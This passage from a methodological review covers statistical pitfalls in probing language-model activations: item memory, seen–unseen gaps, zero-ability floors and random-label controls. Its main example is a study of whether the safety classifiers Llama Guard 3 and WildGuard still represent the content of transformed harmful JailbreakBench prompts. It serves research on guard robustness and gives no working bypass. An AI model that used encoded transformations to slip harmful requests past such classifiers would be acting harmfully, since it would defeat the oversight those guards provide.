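If half the content and half the identity survive (*c* = *r* = 0.5), the mean margin is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for seen items and 0.5 for unseen ones. The variance is 2 × 125/200 = 1.25, so σ is about 1.12. The values of *R* are 1.26 and 0.63, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.74. The other rows of the table follow the same way, and the last two columns give the difference between seen and unseen items on each scale.

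| Condition | c | r | AUROC, seen | AUROC, unseen | Gap in AUROC | Gap in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decoded | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half decoded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Fully decoded | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Identity without content | 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the transformed activations contain everything that distinguishes one prompt from another except the content the experimenter is looking for. An experimenter can create this case deliberately by fitting the probe to random labels. The probe's AUROC on items from its fitting data is 0.84, well above the zero-ability floor of 0.50 from the first row, even though the target content is absent. The probe also scores 0.84 on unseen items when all the content survives, so that score could mean either complete decoding or none. The floor would stay at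 0.50 even if the probe had memorised far more, because the traces in its weights match nothing when *r* is zero.

These numbers are constructed and don't show how large the effect is in any real model. The probe is also simpler than logistic regression, which lets items contribute unequally to its weights and can fit its data more closely. The class-mean probe in the example classifies about 98% of its own plain fitting items correctly, whereas a logistic regression with a weak enough penalty could classify all of them correctly. Real activations also don't spread evenly over 200 dimensions, and a transformation will preserve some prompts better than others. The memory term should still grow with *r*, because any linear probe of this kind contains its fitting items in its weights.

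### The seen–unseen gap

The example also suggests a way to measure the memory. The experimenter fits one probe on a random subset of the plain items, then scores it separately on the transformed versions of those items and of the remaining items. The seen–unseen gap is the first score minus the second. Both scores come from the same weights and the same condition, so apart from chance, they should differ only because the probe's fitting data included the plain versions of one group.

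Zhang and colleagues used half the items for fitting, so the two groups were the same size, and averaged over 200 random splits. They found large gaps on several transformations that the base model could decode and almost none on those it could not decode at all.

Memory can be measured by comparing a single probe's scores on seen and unseen items. Comparing a probe fitted on all the items with one scored on held-out items would overstate memory, because the second probe has less fitting data and would score lower even without any memory. Suppose there are 200 items in the example and everything survives the transformation. A probe fitted on all 200 scores 0.958 on them, and a probe fitted on 100 scores 0.841 on the other 100. The difference is 0.117, but 0.035 of it is unrelated to memory, because the larger probe would score only 0.876 on new items. The single-probe comparison avoids this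 problem, but its result applies only to the probe tested. In the example, the gap between seen and unseen items is 0.136 for the probe fitted on 100 items and only about 0.08 for the probe fitted on 200, because each item then has a smaller share of the weights.

Unseen items sometimes resemble items in the fitting half. If the data contain two paraphrases of the same request, one may end up in the fitting half and raise the score of the other. A related prompt with the opposite label would lower it. Zhang and colleagues' corpus pairs every harmful prompt with a benign one on the same topic, and they split the two sets independently, so a held-out harmful prompt has its benign counterpart in the fitting half about half the time. If the two prompts share some peculiarities, the counterpart's trace pushes the harmful prompt towards the benign side. In the model above, this lowers the margins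 of seen and unseen items by the same amount on average, so the difference between the margins is still correct, but the held-out score is somewhat too low.

The gap also doesn't reveal the model's own memory of published prompts, which can raise both scores equally. A high score on unseen items may not be due to the target either. Nadaf fitted a small neural network to predict answers from activations and split the data by input, so that no test input appeared in the fitting data. When the task was to name an object's colour, the correct answer was among the network's top ten predictions 82–88% of the time. A control network fitted to shuffled answers did at least as well on all six models, because there are only a few common colours.

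### Comparing gaps on the normal scale

The last two rows of the table have the same memory term, since *M* is 1.00 in both. Yet the gap in AUROC is 0.34 when there is no content and 0.14 when all of it survives. AUROC can't go above 1, so a probe that scores 0.84 without memory has less room to gain from it than one that scores 0.50. Raising *R* by 0.1 adds about 0.04 to an AUROC near 0.5, but only about 0.005 to one near 0.98.

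This matters when testing whether memory grows with ability. Between the half-decoded and fully decoded rows, the gap rises from 0.63 to 1.00 on the normal scale but falls slightly in AUROC, from 0.16 to 0.14, so an experimenter who looked only at AUROC might conclude that memory doesn't increase. Most statistical software can convert each AUROC by finding the value of *R* for which Φ(*R*) equals it. The gap on the normal scale is the difference between the converted scores.

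The conversion assumes roughly normal scores and becomes unstable when the AUROC is close to 1. With 50 positive and 50 negative items, there are 2,500 pairs. If one pair is in the wrong order, the AUROC is 0.9996 and *R* is about 3.4. If every pair is in the right order, the AUROC is 1 and *R* is infinite. When the probe is almost perfect on seen items, a precise value for the gap on this scale would therefore be meaningless, and it is better to report both AUROCs unconverted.

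### What makes the memory weaker

Fitting the probe on more items reduces each item's share of the weights. With 1,000 items instead of 100, and everything else in the example unchanged, full decoding gives 0.93 on seen items and 0.91 on unseen ones. Identity without content gives 0.55, down from 0.84 with 100 items.

Hewitt and Liang's result is compatible with the example here, although it appears to show the opposite. In their part-of-speech experiments, cutting the fitting data to a tenth or a hundredth was one way to make probes more selective. But they scored the random tags on test sentences, where a probe can recall tags only for words that also occur in the fitting data, and fewer fitting sentences cover fewer words. Hewitt and Liang also suggest that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn a separate tag for every word. The example here instead fixes the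 items and scores the probe on how well it recalls those it was fitted on.

Reducing the number of dimensions helps if the discarded ones contain little content. Suppose the experimenter could remove 150 of the 200 dimensions and keep all of μ. The squared lengths of *u* and *v* would fall from 100 to 25, and full decoding would give 0.94 on seen items and 0.90 on unseen ones. Identity without content would give 0.62. In practice nobody knows in advance which dimensions to keep, and choosing them using the test items' labels reintroduces item memory.

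The number of items and the number of dimensions matter mainly through their ratio. If every dimension contributes equally to *s²*, the memory part of the margin is proportional to *D/n*. *RAPTOR* (2026) studies logistic probes with a penalty on large weights. It tests, on real language-model embeddings, the related prediction that a probe's accuracy depends on the ratio of items to dimensions. It also uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that the penalty is essential for finding a stable direction when there are many dimensions.

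Regularisation here is the penalty on large weights, and strengthening it keeps the probe from fitting individual items too closely. A least-squares probe with no penalty fits all 100 plain items exactly, using the smallest weights that can. In the example with full decoding, it would score 0.98 on seen items, the same as the class-mean probe, but only 0.76 on unseen items, compared with 0.84 for the class-mean probe. On the normal scale, the gap between seen and unseen items is 1.29 without a penalty and 1.00 for the class-mean probe, which is what logistic regression becomes under a very strong penalty. Regularisation alone therefore doesn't remove the memory, because every item is still in the sum even when all have equal shares.

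Hewitt and Liang tested such measures. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which forces its 45 outputs to depend on only ten directions, reduced its accuracy on random tags from 71.2% to 64.0% and barely affected the real task (97.2% to 97.0%). Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%. Penalising large weights also helped at some settings, but dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during fitting, did not help reliably. With 40% dropout, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell to 67.3%, but the MLP's rose to 93.4%. A probe that separates harmful from benign prompts already has only one direction, so its rank can't be reduced further.

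## A case in which the floor missed the confound

In a preprint from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues built a zero-ability floor and then measured, in the same experiment, a confound that the floor had missed. They tested whether the activations of two open-weight safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), still represent a prompt's content after its text is transformed. They used 19 exactly reversible transformations. Here, a condition is readable if the classifier's base model could restate at least some of the transformed prompts. Seven conditions were readable for Llama Guard 3 and five for WildGuard, which left 12 and 14 zero-ability conditions.

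### How they took a reading

The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a benign one on the same topic. Zhang and colleagues transformed only the request and put the result in a fixed wrapper that named the transformation.

Both classifiers have 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues saved the activations at the input to each layer for two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt, giving 64 layer–position cells. They fitted a logistic regression at each cell on the 200 plain prompts and scored it on the 200 transformed ones. They took the highest of the 64 AUROCs as the reading for each condition.

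Picking the best of 64 scores inflates the result, so Zhang and colleagues also picked the best of 64 in their significance test. They shuffled the labels of the transformed prompts 200 times, kept the fitted directions fixed, and recorded the highest of the 64 scores each time. A condition passed if its p-value was below 0.05. The p-value could not fall below 1/201, because they counted the real labelling along with the 200 shuffles. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this correction is necessary because a test that went through every permutation could never return zero, so a test that samples only some of them shouldn't either. A result of 1/201 means only that none of the 200 shuffles scored as high as the real labels.

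### From 17 conditions to three

This free permutation test admitted 17 of the 19 conditions on Llama Guard 3 and 12 on WildGuard. Prompt length can explain much of this result. The harmful prompts average 86.0 characters and the benign ones 73.8. Ranking the prompts by length alone would give an AUROC of 0.654. All 19 transformations preserve this difference in length.

A rough calculation shows that a probe responding only to length could easily pass the test. With 100 prompts in each class, an AUROC computed on shuffled labels has a standard error of about 0.04 around 0.5. Even if all 64 cells were independent, the highest AUROC would exceed 0.63 in only 5% of shuffles. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the actual 5% threshold is even lower.

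Zhang and colleagues' second test shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, using ten length bands, so a probe that reads length scores about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Six conditions passed this test on Llama Guard 3 and seven passed on WildGuard. One of the six was the zero-ability condition that Zhang and colleagues had originally built their study around, and it passed with the lowest possible p-value.

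They then added a floor, set at the mean reading over the zero-ability conditions plus two standard deviations. Four conditions per classifier were above it. When they repeated the measurements with an item-level holdout and recomputed the floors in the same way, three conditions were still above the floor on Llama Guard 3 and four on WildGuard.

| Screen | Llama Guard 3: admitted | Of these, zero ability | WildGuard: admitted | Of these, zero ability |
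|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free permutation test | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Length-matched test | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Adding the floor | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Adding the item-level holdout | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The zero-ability columns count false positives, assuming that a classifier can't decode what its base model can't restate. The first row gives minimums because only seven conditions were readable for Llama Guard 3, so at least ten of the 17 admitted conditions had nothing to decode. The same subtraction gives a minimum of seven for WildGuard.

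### Judging a floor by its own controls

The table shows no remaining false positives with the floor applied, but the count would have been zero whatever the readings were. Zhang and colleagues computed the floor from the zero-ability conditions, and their software doesn't allow a condition in that set to be admitted. They acknowledge that this guarantees a zero and don't treat it as a test the floor passed. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the general error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select or define variables and then to draw conclusions about them.

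The rule against admitting controls made a difference on one of the two classifiers, where the highest control was 2.11 standard deviations above the controls' mean and would have cleared a floor set at two. On the other classifier, the highest control was 1.58 standard deviations above the mean.

Even without that rule, a control would have difficulty clearing the floor, because its own score raises the mean and standard deviation used to calculate the floor. Zhang and colleagues use this formula only when there are at least five controls. In a set of five, no value can be more than 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so all five would fail to clear the floor whatever the probe had read.

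A fairer test would leave out one control at a time and compute the floor from the others. The control at 2.11 would then be between 2.7 and 3 standard deviations above the mean of the rest, and the one at 1.58 would be just under 2. The floor would have let through at least one false positive on the first classifier and none on the second.

The floor adds little beyond the ability measurements. It removed two conditions on Llama Guard 3 and three on WildGuard. Four of the five were zero-ability conditions, which an experimenter could have excluded using the ability measurements alone. The fifth was a readable condition on Llama Guard 3. The floor is meant for judging readable conditions, where the ability measurements can't show whether a probe's reading reflects content.

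The floor has some independent support on WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues repeated the length-matched test with five and 20 bands instead of ten. The result changed with the number of bands for three WildGuard conditions, the same three that the floor rejected, even though the banding uses no information about ability. The two methods disagreed on Llama Guard 3, where the zero-ability condition at the centre of the original study passed with five, ten and 20 bands and only the floor excluded it.

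### Memory in the readable conditions

None of the screens before the holdout dealt with item memory. Zhang and colleagues measured it by the seen–unseen gap, averaged over their 200 random splits. The gap was between 0.147 and 0.238 on seven readable pairs of classifier and condition and between −0.011 and 0.048 on the controls, which is the pattern item memory should produce.

The smallest gap in the readable group is about three times the largest among the controls, and AUROC probably understates the contrast. The pair with the highest reading scored 0.845 on unseen items and, since its gap was at least 0.147, at least 0.992 on seen items. That is a gap of at least 1.4 on the normal scale. A control that scored 0.65 on unseen items and had the largest gap in its group would have a gap of only 0.13 on the same scale. The 1.4 is imprecise because the seen score is so close to 1, but the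 difference between the two gaps is large.

The floors therefore hardly changed under the holdout. One moved by 0.003 and the other by 0.020, and they ended at 0.707 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.661 for WildGuard. Meanwhile, the readings that Zhang and colleagues would otherwise have reported fell by 0.04 to 0.20. There were seven of these as well, but only five are among the seven pairs with published gaps, so the two ranges shouldn't be matched pair by pair. (Eight pairs had cleared the original floor. Zhang and colleagues excluded one of them because of a separate check that doesn't involve the probe.)

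The highest reading fell by 0.140, from 0.985 to 0.845. On the normal scale, its excess over the floor shrank from about 1.6 to 0.47, so about 70% of the apparent evidence of content disappeared. The smaller fitting set can't explain much of the fall, because the seen–unseen gap is at least as large as the whole fall.

The original score of 0.985 was already suspiciously high. When Zhang and colleagues cross-validated a probe within plain text at the same cell, it scored 0.935 on prompts it hadn't seen. A transformation can hardly make content easier to read than it was in plain text, so a transferred probe that beats the plain-text score is probably recognising items. An experimenter can make this comparison without measuring the model's ability.

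With the holdout, the reading was 0.09 below the plain-text score instead of 0.05 above it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the transformation. Some of it may come from the smaller fitting set, because the holdout fits each probe on 100 prompts and five-fold cross-validation fits each on 160.

Item memory also affected the readings for individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues count a harmful prompt as decoded if it scores higher than 75% of the benign prompts in the same condition, so about a quarter would qualify by chance. When the probe was fitted on all the items, 94–99% of harmful prompts counted as decoded in four of the six pairs that survived every screen. With the holdout, the figure was 63–79% across all six.

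After Zhang and colleagues removed the confound, six of the seven readings still cleared their recomputed floors, by 0.052 to 0.139. Most of the conclusions drawn with the original floor therefore held up, even though it had missed a large confound. They warn that another confound of the same size would eliminate whole conditions. Memorization of published prompts could be one, since JailbreakBench is public, but it would have to be stronger for the harmful prompts than for the benign ones, which appear in the same benchmark.

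### A reading of 0.706 against a floor of 0.707

The seventh pair, a readable condition on Llama Guard 3, scored 0.706 under the holdout, about 0.001 below its floor. Across the 200 splits, the middle 95% of its scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, with the floor near the centre of that range.

The usual way to judge such a shortfall is the Hanley–McNeil approximation, which *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* applies to comparisons between medical tests. For an AUROC of *A* with *n₁* positive and *n₀* negative examples, the squared standard error is

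SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 100 examples of each class and *A* = 0.706, the standard error is 0.037. With the 50 of each class in a single split, it is 0.052. The shortfall is a few hundredths of either figure.

The floor is uncertain too. An estimate of the mean plus two standard deviations from 12 independent, normally distributed values has a standard error of about half a standard deviation. The real controls are probably less informative than 12 independent values because they are all transformations of the same 200 prompts.

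The range from 0.63 to 0.79 shows how much the score depends on which half of these prompts the probe has seen. It does not show how the score would change with new prompts, so it is not a confidence interval, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, describe a related problem with standard intervals. Each data point is used for both fitting and testing, so the scores from different folds are correlated and the usual variance estimate is too small.

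Zhang and colleagues give a better reason for withdrawing the result than the shortfall of a thousandth. Under the holdout, this condition scored below one of the zero-ability conditions on the same classifier. If a condition with nothing to decode can score higher, 0.706 isn't evidence of decoded content.

It isn't evidence that content is missing either. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. To argue for absence, a researcher can use an equivalence test, which requires deciding in advance how small an effect counts as negligible. Suppose an experimenter had decided that any excess over the floor of less than 0.05 was negligible. She would have to show that the true score is below 0.757. With a standard error of 0.037, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.77, so the data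 couldn't establish absence even if she knew the floor exactly.

A larger sample would narrow that interval, but a negative probe result would still be weak evidence of absence. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a probing test for benchmark contamination, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* include the same caution about their own probes.

Zhang and colleagues therefore classify results as present, absent or unmeasured. "Absent" can apply only to individual prompts, not to a whole condition. If a condition passes the screens, each prompt counts as decoded or not decoded according to its score. If the condition fails, their software returns no value for any of its prompts, so that nobody can later mistake a missing measurement for a negative one.

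The same confusion also arises in records of automated checks. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examines a system that records "pass" whether a check found no problems or never ran. The paper recommends a separate entry for checks that did not run.

The label "unmeasured" still covers two situations. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes uninterpretable results, such as a poor-quality scan, from intermediate ones, which fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. Intermediate results are valid and carry some information. The reading of 0.706 seems to be intermediate, whereas a condition where the probe picks up nothing beyond prompt length is closer to uninterpretable. Publishing the score and its spread along with the label lets readers tell the two cases apart.

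A rule for borderline results should also apply in both directions. On WildGuard, one condition cleared its floor by only 0.004, and its spread included the floor. Zhang and colleagues describe it as passing but not established. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which also separates findings from uninformative results, asks researchers to declare the boundary before they extract the data.

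Zhang and colleagues only partly met that standard. They set the floor's multiplier at 2.0, but judged that choice by the range of multipliers that would leave every decision unchanged, which they could only calculate from the readings. The range was 2.11 to 3.44 on one classifier and 1.58 to 2.12 on the other. Under their own rule, a multiplier outside the range is a defect, so 2.0 is a defect on the first classifier. They disclose this and point out that it did not affect the results because the software has a rule against admitting controls.

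### Does the gap depend on ability?

Zhang and colleagues call the leak "ability-dependent", but they don't plot the gap against graded ability or list each condition's ability score. They base the claim on a comparison of two groups, readable conditions and conditions the base model never restated. The result fits a gap that grows steadily with ability and a gap that jumps to its full size as soon as the model can restate anything equally well.

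The readable group's seven gaps also come from only four closely related transformations, applied to the same 200 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues report no gap for the other five readable pairs. The difference between the groups is hard to attribute to chance because the groups don't overlap, but a significance test that treated the seven gaps as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

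Cell selection may have made the gaps larger. For each condition, Zhang and colleagues used the cell where a probe fitted on all the items scored highest. Item memory raises that score in readable conditions, so a cell with strong item memory was more likely to be chosen. The researchers don't report choosing the cell again within each split, so the held-out prompts influenced the choice, and the held-out readings may be slightly too high. The recomputed floors probably share some of that inflation.

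The data are also correlational, because nobody varied a model's ability while keeping the transformation the same. Transformations that a model can restate may leave more of the original token sequence intact, and that alone could help a probe match a prompt to its plain version. The zero-ability conditions can't rule this out because they may differ from the readable ones in both the model's ability and how much of the token sequence is left intact.

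The size of the gap is particularly uncertain because the experiment used two classifiers and one English corpus. The gap would probably be smaller with more than 200 fitting items.

Zhang and colleagues measured ability on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7b-v0.3, which aren't quite the models the classifiers were built from. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, that classifier is a fine-tuned version of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) gives WildGuard's starting point as Mistral-7b-v0.3. If a classifier can decode something that the corresponding instruction-tuned model can't, a condition the classifier can read has been misclassified as a control. That condition would probably have a larger gap than the true controls and narrow the contrast between the groups, so this kind of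 mistake is unlikely to have produced the result.

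## Testing a control before relying on it

An experimenter can test a control before using it to set a floor. The first tests below check that the control contains none of the target, and the rest check that the confound is as strong in the control as in the condition of interest.

### Asking the model to write out the input

The usual test for the target is restatement, in which the experimenter shows the model each transformed input, asks it to write out the original, and scores the match. If the model recovers any of the inputs, the condition can't serve as a zero-ability control. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the guards' base models, asking for only the original text and allowing up to 256 tokens of output.

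Scoring that is too strict can make a readable condition look like a control. Zhang and colleagues first counted only exact matches as recoveries. When they rescored the saved responses, they found that they had marked some genuine recoveries as failures.

A looser rule can instead accept wrong responses. "Write a short guide to baking bread" and "Write a short guide to picking locks" share most of their characters, so a response can look similar to the original but miss its subject. Shared openings like this could raise character similarity to 0.9 with none of the harmful content present. The final rule therefore accepts a response if it contains the original, or if its character similarity is at least 0.75 and it has at least 60% of the original's content words. A response with at least 80% of the content words passes regardless of their order, because some transformations rearrange words.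 The researchers also flagged responses that copied 24 or more characters of the transformed text.

A pass threshold on word overlap hides partial ability, since a response with half the content words can count as a failure. The experimenter should look at the raw overlap scores as well as the pass rate. Scoring each response against the original of a different prompt gives one baseline. If responses match their own originals better than they match those of other prompts, the model has recovered some of the content, and its ability in that condition isn't zero.

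The test can also overstate ability. A model that saw a benchmark in training may complete a well-known prompt from a few recovered words, so it's worth repeating the test with unpublished prompts. The model has up to 256 tokens to work through the text, while the probe reads activations from a single pass over a prompt that doesn't ask for decoding. A model might be able to restate a text piece by piece without representing its overall meaning at the position where the probe reads.

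Measuring ability on a related model, such as a guard's base model, can misclassify a readable condition as a control. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mistake is conservative because it raises the floor and so can only remove conditions from the results. That is true for the target, but the floor can still be too low if the controls lack a confound.

### When a model represents more than it can say

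Even a well-scored restatement test measures only what a model can express. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested whether language models could pick the larger of two numbers when one was in scientific notation, for example 5.7 × 10² or 580. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes on the same models' activations were right 93.5–98.9% of the time on held-out pairs. Anyone judging Mistral-7B by its answers, which were right 50.0% of the time, would have classed this as a zero-ability condition, even though its probe was right 96.4% of the time.

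Some of the failures came from the prompt, which included one worked example. Llama-2-7B ignored the numbers and chose whichever position had held the correct answer in the example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, the model switched to the other position. All the models did better with more examples, though the gains levelled off at around five. An experimenter should therefore try several prompts with several worked examples before concluding that a model has no ability. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. It is a more demanding check, but it is harder to interpret because it may teach the model a skill it didn't have.

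The probe may have done the comparison itself, because the activations encode the logarithm of each number roughly linearly and a linear probe could subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues think that at least four of the seven models make the comparison internally, because the probes for those models stayed much more accurate on close pairs than a comparison of estimated magnitudes did. For a control, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe makes the comparison, because any target that a probe can work out from the activations can raise the floor.

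This study shows that hidden knowledge is possible, but not that it is common in text a model can't read. The models could easily read the numbers and compared those in the same notation with 100% accuracy, whereas a model given an unfamiliar cipher may have no knowledge to express. The probes were also scored on the same kind of question they were fitted on, and they did worse when transferred. A magnitude probe fitted on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, while one fitted on both notations had an R² above 0.998. A transferred probe would therefore miss some hidden knowledge, and only what it detects can raise the floor.

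A more direct check is to fit a new probe inside the control condition and score it on held-out items. A refitted probe is too permissive to prove that a model has decoded a text, but its permissiveness helps in finding flaws in a control. If the new probe beats a text-only classifier given the same transformed inputs, the condition may contain the target, and the experimenter should leave it out of the floor until the reason is known. A score near chance is reassuring but not conclusive, since a probe fitted on a few hundred items can miss a weak signal.

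### Comparing the gap in both conditions

The simplest test for item memory is to measure the seen–unseen gap in the control and in the tested condition, using the same probes and the same random splits. If the gap is clearly larger in the tested condition, as it is with Zhang and colleagues' controls, the control lacks some of the item memory and its floor will be too low.

Similar gaps in the two conditions show only that the control includes the probe's memory of items. The gaps don't measure topic recognition or the model's own memory of published prompts, so the control may still lack either one.

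### Random labels that stay with the item

Another test is to give each item a random label, shared by every version of that item, then fit a probe on the plain versions and score it on the transformed versions of the same items. The labels are unrelated to harmfulness, so a score well above 0.5 means that the probe is relying on item identity. If the tested condition gives such a score and the control doesn't, the control is missing the confound.

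Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues developed this test for medical data in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017). Studies that use phones to diagnose disease often have many recordings from each person, so a classifier meant to detect Parkinson's disease can instead learn to recognise each person and recall their diagnosis. In probing terms, a person corresponds to an item and a recording to one version of it.

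Their procedure has four steps:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label.
2. Divide the recordings into the same fitting and test sets as in the real analysis.
3. Fit a classifier with the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

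The shuffle has to come before the split so that each person's recordings have the same random label in both sets. A classifier that recognises the person then gets the label right. The shuffled scores form a null distribution of what recognition alone can achieve. The fraction counted in the last step is the p-value for the claim that the classifier has learned anything about the disease.

The median of the shuffled scores measures how strong recognition is. To test whether the median is above chance, Chaibub Neto and colleagues also shuffle the recordings, which breaks their link to the people, and repeat the whole procedure. With their settings, this takes 300,000 fits. For AUROC, they offer a shortcut that compares the median with the scores uninformative predictions would produce. With 100 test items in each class, those scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a median above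 about 0.57 is enough to show that recognition plays a part. A lower median doesn't rule out recognition, because the median of many shuffles varies much less than a single score.

They applied the test to 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 men without it, matched by age, each with at least 100 recordings. A classifier using voice recordings had an AUROC of 0.952, but the median with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954 (p = 0.58). The classifier was recognising voices and showed no sign of detecting the disease. A second classifier, using data from a finger-tapping task, also recognised people, but it did better with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones (p = 0.014), so it had learned something about Parkinson's too.

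This test is easy to run incorrectly on a probe. Zhang and colleagues rejected shuffling the labels before the fit because the AUROC collapsed to 0.5. They attribute this to a nearly constant classifier, which is hard to reconcile with a probe that interpolates. Their scoring method would be enough to explain an average of 0.5. They describe shuffling the fitting labels but not the test labels, so a probe that had memorised every random label would still be scored against the real ones. To detect item memory, the experimenter has to score the probe against the same random labels used to fit it.

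The test can also indicate recognition when people differ only in the real property. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 20 people whose data differed only by disease, and the median score with shuffled labels was still 0.55. With so few people, randomly shuffled labels usually match the real ones for somewhat more or less than half of them. The classifier can learn this chance relationship, which also holds in the test set because the people are the same. The effect shrinks as the number of people grows.

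Randomizing the labels also breaks their link with length and topic, so recognition is the only confound left in the null. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched people by age before testing because a classifier that detected age could otherwise have beaten the null without learning anything about the disease.

### The dispute over splitting by subject

Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed their test to settle an argument about how to split data. The tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* describes the two options. A record-wise split assigns each recording separately, so the same person can appear in both the fitting and the test data. A subject-wise split puts all of a person's recordings in the same set, just as an item-level holdout keeps all of an item's prompts together.

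Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued that a test set should relate to the fitting data as future patients will. They recommended subject-wise splits because a diagnostic tool will be used on people who weren't in the fitting data. They found that record-wise splits could greatly understate a classifier's error because the classifier had learned to identify individuals.

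*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* agrees that this could happen but questions the remedy. If the dataset has few people and they differ a lot, the training data may lack the kinds of people in the test data. The classifier then underfits, failing to learn the general pattern, and the subject-wise error is too high. A large difference in error between the two splits therefore doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

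Random labels can separate these explanations. Underfitting can lower a score on new people, but it can't produce an AUROC of 0.954 on randomly assigned diagnoses. Chaibub Neto and colleagues conclude that underfitting alone can't explain the difference in their data. They did find signs of it in the tapping data, where the subject-wise result was weaker with 22 people (p = 0.055) and improved with up to 290. So Little was right that a subject-wise split can hide a real effect in a small sample.

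The same objection applies to an item-level holdout, because a probe's score may fall when it is fitted on fewer items. Zhang and colleagues tested this for their counts of harmful prompts that a guard represented but didn't block, which fell by factors of 1.6 to 5.6 under the holdout. They also scored each half-data probe on the items it was fitted on, and found that memorizing those items accounted for 97–123% of the drop. The smaller fitting set slightly raised the count in five of six cases.

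### A null to beat, not a correction

The constructed example shows how to interpret the result. Each item's activations combine a shared content direction with a much longer part specific to that item, its identity. With random labels, the probe's AUROC on items from its fitting data is 0.50 when the transformation preserves nothing, 0.81 when it preserves half of the content and identity, and 0.92 when it preserves everything.

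| What survives the transformation | Real labels, seen items | Real labels, unseen items | Random labels, seen items | Random labels, unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half of content and identity | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| All content and identity | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Identity without content | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The first row is the zero-ability control. It scores 0.50 with random labels on seen items, so it cannot serve as a floor for any of the other rows. In the last row, the ordinary probe scores 0.84, which is above 0.50 but below the 0.92 that recognition achieves with random labels, so the identity null correctly rejects it.

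Subtracting item memory from the score can make a model that decoded everything appear to have decoded almost nothing. With everything preserved, random labels score 0.42 above chance, and subtracting that from 0.98 leaves 0.56. The held-out score, which contains no item memory, is 0.84.

Part of the error comes from subtracting AUROCs directly. Subtracting on the normal scale instead gives 2.00 − 1.41 = 0.59, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.72 and is still too low. The rest of the error arises because memory contributes different amounts to the two probes. The weights of a probe fitted on random labels contain almost nothing but traces of items. A probe fitted on real labels also contains the content direction, which adds noise when it is used to recognise items, so its memory contributes only 1.00 on the normal scale.

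Beating the null shows that the probe has learned something beyond the items, but not how much. Beating it can also be difficult when memory is strong. With 50 items in each class, scores on random labels would have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.03, so even the 0.98 for complete decoding would be only about two standard deviations above the null. A holdout would show the content much more clearly.

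### Controls that cannot fail

The last column of the table is 0.50 in every row. When the experimenter shuffles labels across items and scores the probe on items it hasn't seen, the label of each test item is independent of everything in the fitting data, so even a probe that has memorised every item it was fitted on can't predict the labels of new ones. Chaibub Neto and colleagues make the same point about subject-wise splits, where the shuffled scores always centre on chance. A score near 0.5 on this control is therefore not evidence about whether the probe has memorised items. Shuffling only the test labels can't detect memorisation either, because remembering an item's label doesn't help predict its reshuffled one.

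These shuffles can still show whether a score depends on the labels at all. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models of electrical brain recordings, refits its probes on shuffled labels and keeps test subjects out of the fitting data in its main analysis. It limits its conclusion to label dependence and says that its analyses do not test for other confounding.

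Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) used another control of this kind in *Have I Seen Enough?*, where they probed video-language models for whether the video so far contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The control reads the final prompt token before the model has done any processing. That token is the same for every example of a given question, so the AUROC is exactly 0.500. They report this value as a check on the code but say the control "cannot fail" and should never count as evidence on its own.

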